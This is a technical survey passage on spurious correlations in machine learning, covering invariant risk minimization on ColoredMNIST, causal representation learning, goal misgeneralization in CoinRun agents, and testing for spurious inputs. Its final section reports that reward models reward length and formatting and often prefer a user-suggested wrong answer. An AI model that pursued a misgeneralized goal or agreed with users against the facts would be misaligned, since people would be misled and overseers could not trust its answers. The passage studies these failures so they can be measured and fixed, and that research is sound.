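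The best-known result comes from ColoredMNIST. Each image is labelled by whether its digit is below 5, but 25% of the labels are wrong. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images and 17.1% on the test images. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, where a network trained only on grey images reached a similar 73.0%. However, the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings for IRMv1, which an engineer could not do before deployment.

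### A predictor that passes the check and still uses the colour

*Invariant Risk Minimization* left open whether a predictor that depends on spurious inputs could satisfy both terms of the practical objective. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that it could in a version of ColoredMNIST with only two binary inputs. The label Y is 1 or −1. The first input, the digit, differs from the label in 10% of cases in every environment. The second, the colour, differs from the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

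The table shows the loss, which is half the mean squared error. In the version labeled "Linear", the rule can only be a multiplier. IRMv1 approaches this version as λ grows.

| Predictor | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| full invariant risk minimization | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| linear invariant risk minimization | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
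| always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version does worse in the test environment than ordinary training, although the digit is the more reliable input in both training environments. It predicts 0.96 in the direction of the digit when digit and colour agree and 0.29 when they disagree, but the correct averages in the test environment are 0 and 0.98. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel in the objective, which measures whether multiplying every prediction by a different constant would help. The full version would reject this predictor because it compares the average label separately at each predicted value.

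The linear version still yields this predictor however many environments are added, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each new one. Raising λ increases the reliance on colour.

Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on images with the same proportions. IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the original ColoredMNIST task, but the two did about equally well on the new version. IRMv1 lost its advantage, as the theory predicted, but a standard network did not reproduce the full failure. The predicted disadvantage became more visible when the network processed the digit and the colour separately, as in the two-input model.

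A different weakness of the full version is that several predictors may be invariant. In another of their examples, either of two inputs gives an invariant predictor of Y. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has a loss between 0.455 and 0.5, depending on the environment. If the second happens to have the lower loss in all the training environments, the method chooses it, although its worst-case loss is higher. Requiring the loss to be constant across environments would fix this example, but it would also exclude good predictors whenever the target is noisier in one environment.

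Sampling error makes an exact constraint unusable. Kamath and colleagues considered three environments in which the digit indicated the wrong label in 25% of cases, then changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After that change, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the linear constraint exactly. A moderate λ allows for such errors, but nobody knows how to choose it in advance.

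### Near the training data and far from it

With a flexible encoder, a predictor can also perform well on all the training data and badly elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed one that is nearly identical to the correct predictor on the training data and has almost the best possible value of the penalized objective. In environments where the average of the spurious features is sufficiently different, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly all inputs. If the spurious correlation is reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero.

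The construction works because data with many independent features concentrate in a thin region around their average. The predictor uses the causal features inside the regions the training environments occupy and the spurious features outside them. The penalty covers only the training data, so it does not measure what the predictor does elsewhere. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap. If the environments had more values in common, it would be harder for the predictor to treat each one separately.

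Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives, including one that penalizes the variance of the loss across environments. These alternatives did better on some benchmarks but have the same theoretical weaknesses in this model.

### Benchmarks, replies and current use

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimization, later compared methods for generalizing to new environments. According to Kamath and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that ordinary training matched the best results when it used current networks and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that the choice of λ was often critical.

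*Invariant Risk Minimization* may help explain this. It argues that when people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, so the relationship between the two is often stable across environments and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. ColoredMNIST is different by design, because the colour depends on the label. Ordinary training may therefore do well on photographs and still be unable to remove a strong shortcut, and a special objective that works on ColoredMNIST may be unnecessary for photographs.

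*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) responds to the failures with MRI, a method that requires the average feature given the label, instead of the average label given the feature, to be the same in every environment. The table shows the test loss on two versions of ColoredMNIST. For each invariance method, it gives the result with a simple penalty and with an augmented Lagrangian, an optimization method that adjusts the strength of the constraint during training.

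| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 1.44 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, simple penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI, simple penalty | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| ideal predictor | 0.58 | 0.24 |

IRMv1 with a simple penalty had a loss of 0.69, the same as a classifier that gives both labels a probability of one half, so it learned nothing useful here. On the second version, changing only the optimizer reduced its loss to 0.47, so the failure came partly from the optimization and partly from the objective.

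But the reversed condition can accept the wrong input. In the two-variable regression above, the average of X2 given Y is Y in both environments, because the equation for X2 never changes. The condition therefore gives no grounds for rejecting X2, which predicts Y better than X1 does. The condition suits ColoredMNIST, where the environments change how the colour depends on the label but do not change the digits.

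Researchers still used invariant risk minimization as a comparison method in 2026. In the image experiments of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, it did better than ordinary training on the worst group, but GroupDRO did better still on the two photograph datasets. GroupDRO needs to be given the group of each training image, so researchers can use it only if someone has already identified the shortcut.

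### Recovering the hidden variables

The methods so far look for features that predict well in several environments. Causal representation learning has the more ambitious goal of recovering the hidden variables behind the images and the causal arrows between them. A robot with separate features for the dirt, the soap and the steam could work out the ancestors of any new reward, and predict what happens when someone changes one variable and leaves the others alone.

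One environment is not enough for this in general, even with unlimited images. Suppose two hidden variables, z1 and z2, are independent and standard normal, and every image shows both. Define

u = (z1 + z2) / √2 and v = (z1 − z2) / √2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. A model with u and v as its hidden variables can produce exactly the same images by first converting them back into z1 and z2. The same is true for any other rotation, so no amount of data from this environment is enough to identify the real pair.

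A second environment that changes only z2 can show which model is wrong. If the variance of z2 rises to 4, u and v each have a variance of 2.5 and a correlation of −0.6. Under the wrong model, this one intervention must have changed both variables. If the learner knows that each environment changes a single hidden variable, it can reject that model. It still can't learn the variables' names or units, but an agent doesn't need them.

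The type of intervention matters more here than with observed variables. Suppose z1 is how long the robot has rinsed, and z2 is the steam, with z2 = z1 + ν. An alternative model takes z1 and ν as the hidden variables, with no arrow between them. Changing the noise of z1 or z2 is an intervention on a single variable in either model, so noise interventions cannot distinguish the two. A perfect intervention gives z2 a new distribution that doesn't depend on z1. This makes ν = z2 − z1 correlated with z1, so the alternative model no longer fits an intervention on a single variable.

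Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) prove general results of this kind in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*. They make no assumption about the form of the equations, and the learner does not know which variable each intervention affects. Each image must determine the hidden variables uniquely, which is a continuous version of the block assumption. With two hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough for identification, apart from exceptional coincidences. With any number of variables, their theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each.

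For ten hidden variables, that means twenty interventional environments. The theorem of Peters and colleagues requires ten single interventions for ten observed inputs, plus one observational environment, and it allows noise interventions. Its requirements are weaker because the variables are already known, the equations are linear, and the only goal is to find the parents of one target.

### Weaker requirements

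Other results reduce these requirements. The theorem for any number of variables assumes that the learner knows which two environments intervene on the same variable. Burak Varıcı and colleagues removed this assumption in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), but they still need two perfect interventions on each variable. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023), by Simon Buchholz and colleagues, shows that one intervention per variable is enough, as in the theorem for observed variables, if the hidden variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise. The images may depend on the hidden variables in any invertible way.

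An agent can sometimes supply the interventions itself. In *BISCUIT* (2023), Phillip Lippe and colleagues study a robot whose actions affect some hidden variables at some moments, without the robot knowing which. They show that the variables are identifiable in many common systems if each one has two modes of behaviour, depending on whether the robot interacts with it. The order of events helps because the learner can compare how a variable changes with and without an interaction. This is more useful for things a robot can touch, such as plates and taps, than for things it can't, such as the outdoor temperature.

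Dingling Yao and colleagues connect many of these results in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (ICLR 2025). They argue that the methods work mainly by matching the representation to something that stays the same across parts of the data, and that this invariance need not be causal. For example, two photographs of the same kitchen taken a moment apart may share the plates but not the steam. An encoder that keeps all the information common to both photographs can recover the plates as a group, without separating one plate from another. Researchers can combine whichever invariances hold in their data. Yao and colleagues used this approach to improve estimates of treatment effects from ecological data.

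Recovering a group is often enough for an agent with a fixed reward. In the rinsing example, noise interventions could not show whether the second hidden variable was the steam z2 or the noise ν. But if a reward depended on the steam, the reward's ancestors would be z1 and z2, and the agent could use z1 and ν instead because they contain the same information. It would need the exact variables only to predict the effect of a perfect intervention, such as a fan that keeps the window clear however long the robot rinses.

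Interventions on causes still conflict with the block MDP family, and Lyle's first remedy still applies. An engineer can use environments with these interventions only to learn the encoder, and train the policy where the dynamics are normal. The encoder must also recognize the hidden state in images it has never seen, and none of these identifiability theorems guarantees that it will do so for a camera angle outside the training data.

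## Getting variation when only one environment is available

Many people who train a model have a single dataset and cannot collect the same data in a second environment. More data from the same environment will not separate a cause from a feature that always matches it, so the information that other environments would have supplied has to come from a few unusual examples, the agent's own actions, an assumption about what networks learn first, unlabelled data from the new setting, or someone's knowledge of what is irrelevant.

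### Adding a few exceptions

One option is to break the correlation in a small share of the training data. The best-known test uses the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on new levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for collecting the coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

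Counting collected coins would hide much of this failure, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent did not seek out the coin, and its small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with one that treats the coin as invisible.

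Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end of the level, and raising that share reduced it further.

The exceptions also have to be of the right kind. In a maze game where agents learned to find cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, less variation was enough. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

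In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. When Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The random placement had kept the agent from relying on location, but colour and shape had still always occurred together. Designers therefore have to suspect which features an agent could confuse before they can add exceptions that separate them.

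### How rare the exceptions can be

The 2% from CoinRun does not hold for every task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of levels that separate the wrong goal from the right one, from 0.001% to 10%, in three grid games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough, as it was on the easy synthetic tasks of Sreekumar and Boddeti.

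Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when only a few levels separate that goal from the intended one. Suppose the return in every level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of the levels separate the two goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best return may therefore produce this policy.

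One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best achievable return in a level minus the agent's actual return. An agent that goes to the usual corner and ignores the cheese has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. Selecting high-regret levels therefore shows the agent more of these exceptions, without anyone having to identify the wrong goal in advance. In this game, every regret-based method tested succeeded with 1% exceptions, where ordinary training failed.

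The strongest version also made small edits to the selected levels and calculated the best achievable return exactly. It was robust at every nonzero share tested. But the best return is usually unknown, so the program has to use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In a game with keys and chests, this estimate was so poor that the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

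Even with good estimates, the method needs a simulator or some other source of exceptional levels, and a reward that is correct on those levels. If the reward function also gives points for reaching the empty corner, training the agent on more of them will not help.

### Letting the agent intervene

An agent that can act freely may be able to create the missing variation itself. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, tested this in a grid game where the agent eats food to restore its health and collects keys to open chests. In two of the maps, it usually has a key by the time it eats, so a linear model trained on its experience includes a false causal link from having a key to better health. To correct the model, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat.

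Random actions rarely produce such a sequence. In a simplified example from Volodin and colleagues, the informative state lies at the end of a long path, and one wrong move sends the agent back to the start. If the path takes ten moves with two choices each, random actions complete it about once in 1,000 attempts. If the true cause is visible only 95% of the time, a model that relies on the shortcut has lower error than one that relies on the true cause, because the shortcut fails only when the agent completes the path. More random data will not change that.

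Volodin and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra reward for testing the current model. They compare three versions:

- The loss reward is higher when the model's predictions are worse.
- The edge reward tests one arrow in the causal graph. If the model has an arrow from keys to health, the agent earns more for having many keys and low health.
- The node reward is for setting one variable to a chosen value while keeping the rest of its behaviour similar.

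After each round, they add the new data, refit the model and design the next test. On the two difficult maps, agents that acted randomly or pursued only the game's own reward almost never found the correct causal graph, while agents with the extra rewards found it more often. The loss reward worked best on the map where they compared all three rewards, because the other two require choosing the right arrow or variable to test. On a map with randomly placed items, random actions were enough.

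Even a correct model can't predict some events, so an agent could earn the loss reward by repeatedly watching something random, such as a flickering light, and learn nothing about causes.

The method also needs a person to define variables, such as health and the number of keys, and an environment where experiments are safe. A robot can try washing a plate without soap, but a medical system can't withhold treatment to test its model.

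### Queries and trials in imitation learning

Spurious inputs cause a similar problem when an agent learns by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings. If its input includes the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the brake light is on, because the light comes on whenever the recorded driver brakes. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network fails to brake for a pedestrian.

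De Haan and colleagues reproduced this problem by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in five control tasks. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. In a driving study they cite, a network with information about the car's recent path also predicted the expert better than one without it, but on average it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

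To find the inputs the expert uses, de Haan and colleagues first train one network with random subsets of the inputs hidden. The network also receives a list of which inputs are visible, so it contains a policy for every subset. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 policies. The agent then chooses among these policies in one of two ways.

In the first, the agent picks a subset of the inputs, runs the corresponding policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and the agent picks promising subsets more often in later trials. The regression needs only one weight per input, so the agent doesn't have to test every subset.

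In the second, the agent visits various states, selects those where its policies disagree most and asks the expert what they would do there. A subset scores well if its policy matches the expert's answers. The brake light would be an easy case, because policies that use it disagree with policies that use the pedestrian whenever only one of the two cues is present.

Trials identified the correct inputs in Hopper and in the simpler MountainCar task within tens of episodes. On Hopper, a competing imitation method needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well. Expert queries also found the correct inputs in both tasks. DAgger, the standard method for querying an expert, earned less reward at first and needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert queries did not work on the three Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert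 is an imperfect substitute for earning a high reward.

Both methods work less well when each input mixes causes with spurious variables. When de Haan and colleagues tested this by rotating the inputs in MountainCar, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with trials and from −140 to −165 with queries. For the Atari games, they first had to train a separate network to compress the images into 30 to 50 features, and the compression itself reduced performance.

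*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses control over the starting state instead of expert answers and rewards. The method varies that state to find the misleading inputs, then hides them. On CartPole, its policy performed nearly as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

More human judgements of the same kind can't adequately replace such interventions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a network learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The network still confused causes with spurious inputs after many comparisons.

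### Splitting the data into inferred environments

If the data came from several environments but nobody recorded which example came from which, an analyst can try to infer the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes a method for this called EIIL. It first trains an ordinary network, in the hope that this network will rely on the shortcut. It then divides the examples into the two groups that make the network's predictions least invariant. Finally, it treats the groups as environments and trains a new network with an invariance method.

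On ColoredMNIST, where the ordinary network relies on colour, the ideal split puts images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for invariant risk minimization with the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%. GroupDRO, which was given the true groups, reached 84.6%.

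These results depend on the first network relying on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in ColoredMNIST, which is normally 25%. When it was below 10%, the digit's shape predicted the label better than colour did. A network trained the ordinary way then relied on shape and did well, while EIIL failed because it treated shape as the shortcut. When the first network used only colour, EIIL worked at every share they tested, but building that network requires knowing that colour is the shortcut.

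Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can avoid this dependence using only the pooled inputs and labels. Their example has two binary inputs, shape and colour, each of which may agree with the label:

| Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

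These shares have two possible explanations. Shape may be the stable input, agreeing with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or colour may be the stable input, agreeing 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, both explanations produce the same table.

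Splitting the data does not help to choose between colour and shape. Grouping the examples by whether colour agrees with the label makes shape look stable, because shape agrees 75% of the time in each group. Grouping them by whether shape agrees makes colour look just as stable, at 85% in each group. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label.

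They also built a version of ColoredMNIST in which colour is the stable input. The table shows test accuracy on both versions.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| invariant risk minimization | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL removed colour in both cases, although colour was the right input to use in the second. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) confirms that EIIL can do much worse when its first network isn't strongly biased, and proposes a different way to infer the groups. But the impossibility result applies to any method that uses only inputs and labels.

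Lin and colleagues' method needs an extra piece of information about each example, such as its date or location. Using only this information, it searches for the division into environments that makes the current network's predictions least invariant, while training the network to make them more invariant. In their experiments, it did about as well as invariant risk minimization with the true environments.

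The extra variable must be related to changes in the shortcut but not to changes in how the cause affects the label. Suppose the owners of a kitchen repainted it halfway through the year. The relation between wall colour and dirty plates then varies with the date of the photograph. But if the people labelling the photographs also became stricter about what counts as dirty, the relation between the dirt and the label changed too, and the method could reject the dirt along with the wall colour.

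### Training predictors that disagree

An analyst can learn several explanations of the data rather than one, and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier could tell apart by either the animal or the background. The label of one photograph of a cow in a desert would show which is right.

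DivDis trains a network with several outputs, called heads, which must all predict the training labels. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled images from the new setting. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could use the background and another could predict the opposite from the same background. An optional loss term keeps each head's predicted proportions of cows and camels realistic.

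The analyst then labels the new images on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head with the highest accuracy. Lee and colleagues usually use two heads and 16 labels. When the shortcut matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128 labels.

So few labels can be enough because they are only used to choose between predictors that already exist. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, choosing between two heads with a single label gives the wrong one a quarter of the time. With 15 labels, this falls to about 2%, provided that one head has learned the cause and the other the shortcut.

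Whether that condition holds depends on the unlabelled images. If every cow in them also stands on grass, they do not show how the two explanations differ. If 90% of the animals still appear on their usual background, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on 90% of the images, and training penalizes them for not being independent. The method works best when the new setting thoroughly breaks the correlation, but the analyst may not know whether it does until they label some images.

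An analyst without new labels can check which part of a training image each head uses. This requires either a person who can recognise the shortcut or existing annotations that mark where the animal is.

### Editing the inputs

An analyst who knows which input is spurious can change it directly in the data. In the three-variable example, the analyst can copy every sample, replace the gauge reading x3 in each copy with a random value from its usual distribution, and keep the reward unchanged. This has the same effect as an experiment that sets the gauge at random, because the gauge affects nothing else in the model.

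With 1,000 original samples and their copies, the standard error of the weight on the gauge falls from 0.22 to about 0.02. The edit also works when the gauge exactly equals x2.

If the analyst mistakes x2 for the spurious input and randomizes it instead of the gauge, the edited copies falsely show that changing x2 leaves the reward the same. A regression on the originals and the copies then gives x2 a weight of 0.01 and the gauge a weight of 0.97. With enough data, a regression on the originals alone would have given the correct weights of 1 for x2 and 0 for the gauge.

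The editor must also know what else should change. A robot that learns from pairs of successive images needs the same new wallpaper in both, or it will learn that wallpaper changes at random. Editing steam is harder, because steam lingers from one moment to the next and may hide the plates. If the editor changes only the images of dirty plates, the robot can use visible traces of the editing as a new shortcut.

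A simulator avoids some of these difficulties because it can calculate the consequences of an edit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several kinds of random edits to game levels. In their main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into an exception, so the method needed some exceptions to start with. When edits could move the cheese away from its corner, the method could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original training levels contained no exceptions. The simulator still had to give the correct reward for the edited level, and the researchers had to allow edits that moved the cheese.

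### The options compared

| Option | Outside information required | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add a few exceptions | which inputs to separate, and the correct label or reward once they are separate | the exceptions are too rare or vary the wrong thing |
| Select levels by regret | a source of exceptional levels, a correct reward and a good estimate of the best return | poor estimates lead to the wrong levels |
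| Let the agent intervene | meaningful variables and a safe place to experiment | the agent never reaches the informative state, or it pursues random events |
| Test an imitator's inputs | an expert's answers, or the total reward of trial episodes | each input mixes causes with spurious variables |
| Infer environments | a first network that relies on the shortcut, or a variable such as date or location | the first network relies on the cause, which the method then removes |
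| Train disagreeing predictors | unlabelled data from the new setting and a few labels | the cause and the shortcut still go together in the new data |
| Edit the inputs | which input is spurious, and what else the edit should change | the editor changes a cause, and the model relies on its copy |

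## Testing whether a trained system still uses a spurious input

A robot trained by any of these methods may still rely on the steam, and its training results may not show it. To find out, an engineer has to change the steam without changing the dishes and see what the robot does. The full test has four steps.

1. List the suspected inputs and the causes that must stay fixed.
2. Show the system pairs of observations that differ in only one suspected input, and record how much its output changes.
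3. Run whole episodes with that input set to different values, and compare the returns.
4. Repeat both comparisons in an environment that played no part in training or in choosing between models.

Comparing outputs shows whether the system uses the input, and comparing returns shows whether using it does harm. The engineer needs both comparisons because a robot that reacts to steam soon changes the dishes too, so the causes stay fixed only for a single action. Returns can also fail to reveal a dependence, as the coin counts in CoinRun did.

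If steam makes the robot scrub harder in some states and more gently in others, the average change in output may be zero even though the robot responds to steam. The engineer should therefore also record the average size of the change, ignoring its direction.

Because returns vary from episode to episode, running episodes in pairs that share a starting state and random numbers can reduce the number needed. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the steam lowers the robot's average return by 2 points. Detecting this with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level takes about 390 separate episodes per setting. If the returns within a pair have a correlation of 0.9, about 40 pairs are enough.

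Testing in the new environment is meant to reveal spurious inputs that nobody listed. But a robot may also do badly in a new kitchen because the dishes are dirtier, so a low return there doesn't by itself show that the robot uses a spurious input.

### A weight of 0.2 on the gauge

Suppose a regression on the three-variable example produces the predictor x1 + 0.8 · x2 + 0.2 · x3. If the analyst changes the gauge reading x3 from 0 to 5 and keeps x1 and x2 fixed, the prediction rises by 1. This one pair of inputs shows that the predictor uses the gauge, and the analyst needs no reward data.

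But if the gauge were a cause of the reward, the predictor would be right to use it. To rule this out, the analyst has to force the real gauge to a value and collect the rewards that follow. Overwriting the reading in stored data and keeping the old rewards would assume that the gauge doesn't affect the reward.

The table shows the predictor's errors at several settings of the gauge, where error is again the actual reward minus the prediction. The sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the problem at the 5% significance level, assuming the analyst knows the variance of the reward's noise.

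| Gauge reading | Average error | Mean squared error | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 0 | 1.0008 | 24 million |
| set to 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 10,000 |
| set to 1 | −0.2 | 1.08 | 200 |
| set to 2 | −0.4 | 1.20 | 50 |
| set to 5 | −1.0 | 2.04 | 8 |
| set to 10 | −2.0 | 5.04 | 2 |

Setting the gauge to 0, its usual mean, is a poor test because the average error stays at zero, so the analyst has to rely on the mean squared error. Tests at extreme settings need very few samples, but as before, it is safer to draw the reading at random from its usual distribution. The analyst can then detect the weight of 0.2 with about 200 samples by regressing the errors on the reading.

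### Validation and the choice of model

Accuracy on held-out data from the training environment does not help determine whether a predictor uses the gauge, as the 24 million samples in the first row show. The held-out data contain the same link between x2 and x3 as the training data, so a predictor that uses the gauge does almost as well as the correct one. The problem is worse when the gauge is an exact copy of x2 or the cause is measured with noise, as described earlier.

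*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with synthetic data in which shape determines the label and colour is only correlated with it. As the agreement between colour and label rose to 98%, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy rose towards 99%. When the test data reversed this agreement, the classifier's accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both the training and test data.

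The same problem affects the choice of hyperparameters, settings such as the penalty strength λ that the engineer fixes before training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing them. The engineer can pool validation data from all the training environments, leave out one training environment at a time and test on it, or use validation data from the test environment.

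ColoredMNIST shows the difficulty. Colour predicts the label well in training but is usually wrong in the test environment. Suppose an engineer has to choose between a model that uses only colour and one that uses only shape.

| Data used for the choice | Colour model | Shape model | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooled validation data | 85% | 75% | colour |
| each training environment left out in turn | 85% | 75% | colour |
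| test environment | 10% | 75% | shape |

Choosing a model by its performance in the test environment finds the right model but invalidates the test, because the engineer has used the test labels to learn that colour is unreliable. The resulting 75% does not show how well the method would do in an environment whose labels the engineer has never seen.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing models by their accuracy on the test environment a valid way to compare methods. When they report such results, they allow each method only 20 choices of hyperparameters and no early stopping. This reduces the error from picking a model that scored well by chance, but does not remove it. If 20 equally good models have measured accuracies that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The limit also does not prevent the test environment from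 being used to reject a model that relies on colour, because measuring each model's accuracy there once is enough to do so. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that choosing on the test environment favours methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, because they have more freedom to fit the test data.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on validation data from the training environments avoids this leak, but may select a model that relies on a shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that versions of a model with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test environment, and attributes this largely to spurious correlations in the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses validation data from the training environments to keep its comparisons fair, but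 says this may not be the best way to choose a model.

An engineer with enough environments can use separate ones for training, choosing the model and the final test. The environments for choosing the model must disturb the suspected inputs, for example by colouring digits at random. If the engineer changes the model after seeing the final result, the next test needs a new environment.

### Information that is present but unused

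Researchers often check a representation with a probe, a small model trained to predict some variable from the features. A system can hold information that it never uses, so recovering the steam from the robot's features with a probe doesn't establish that the robot uses the steam. A probe can also succeed when the representation itself contains no information about the variable.

If a representation contains only x1 and x2, a probe can still use x2 to predict the gauge reading, x3, with a correlation of 0.99. This probe fails if the analyst sets the gauge at random. If the representation instead contains all three variables and the next layer gives x3 a weight of zero, the probe succeeds even with a random gauge, but changing the gauge still has no effect on the output.

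Sreekumar and Boddeti trained a network to predict A without relying on features of B. They measured how strongly the learned features for A and B depended on each other, and how far accuracy fell when they set B independently of A. The two results did not always match. Large falls in accuracy always came with strong dependence, but on easy tasks the dependence was strong even though accuracy hardly fell. When noise made A impossible to predict perfectly, stronger dependence went with smaller falls in accuracy, except when broken samples were scarce.

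A more direct check is to remove the variable from the representation and see whether the output changes. A common method is to average the features of examples with a high value of the variable, subtract the average for examples with a low value, and delete the resulting direction from every representation. This intervention on the network can remove too much. In the three-variable example, samples with a high x3 also have a high x2, so the direction points almost equally along both. Deleting it turns the correct predictor x1 + x2 into roughly x1, which would wrongly suggest that the predictor had used the gauge. The analyst can avoid this by building the direction from pairs that differ only in x3.

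### Length, format and agreement in reward models

In current AI systems, these tests matter most for reward models. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

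People may prefer longer answers because they are more complete, but a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four reward models at or near the top of a standard ranking and one older model, DeBERTa. For each school mathematics problem, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a shorter one averaging 171 words and a wordier one averaging 477. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in both comparisons, but none of the five did. DeBERTa favoured the wordy answers, while several newer models penalised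 them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

They also made correct answers sound uncertain by starting them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. To test agreement with the user, they chose questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then had the user suggest an answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the suggested answer.

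| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

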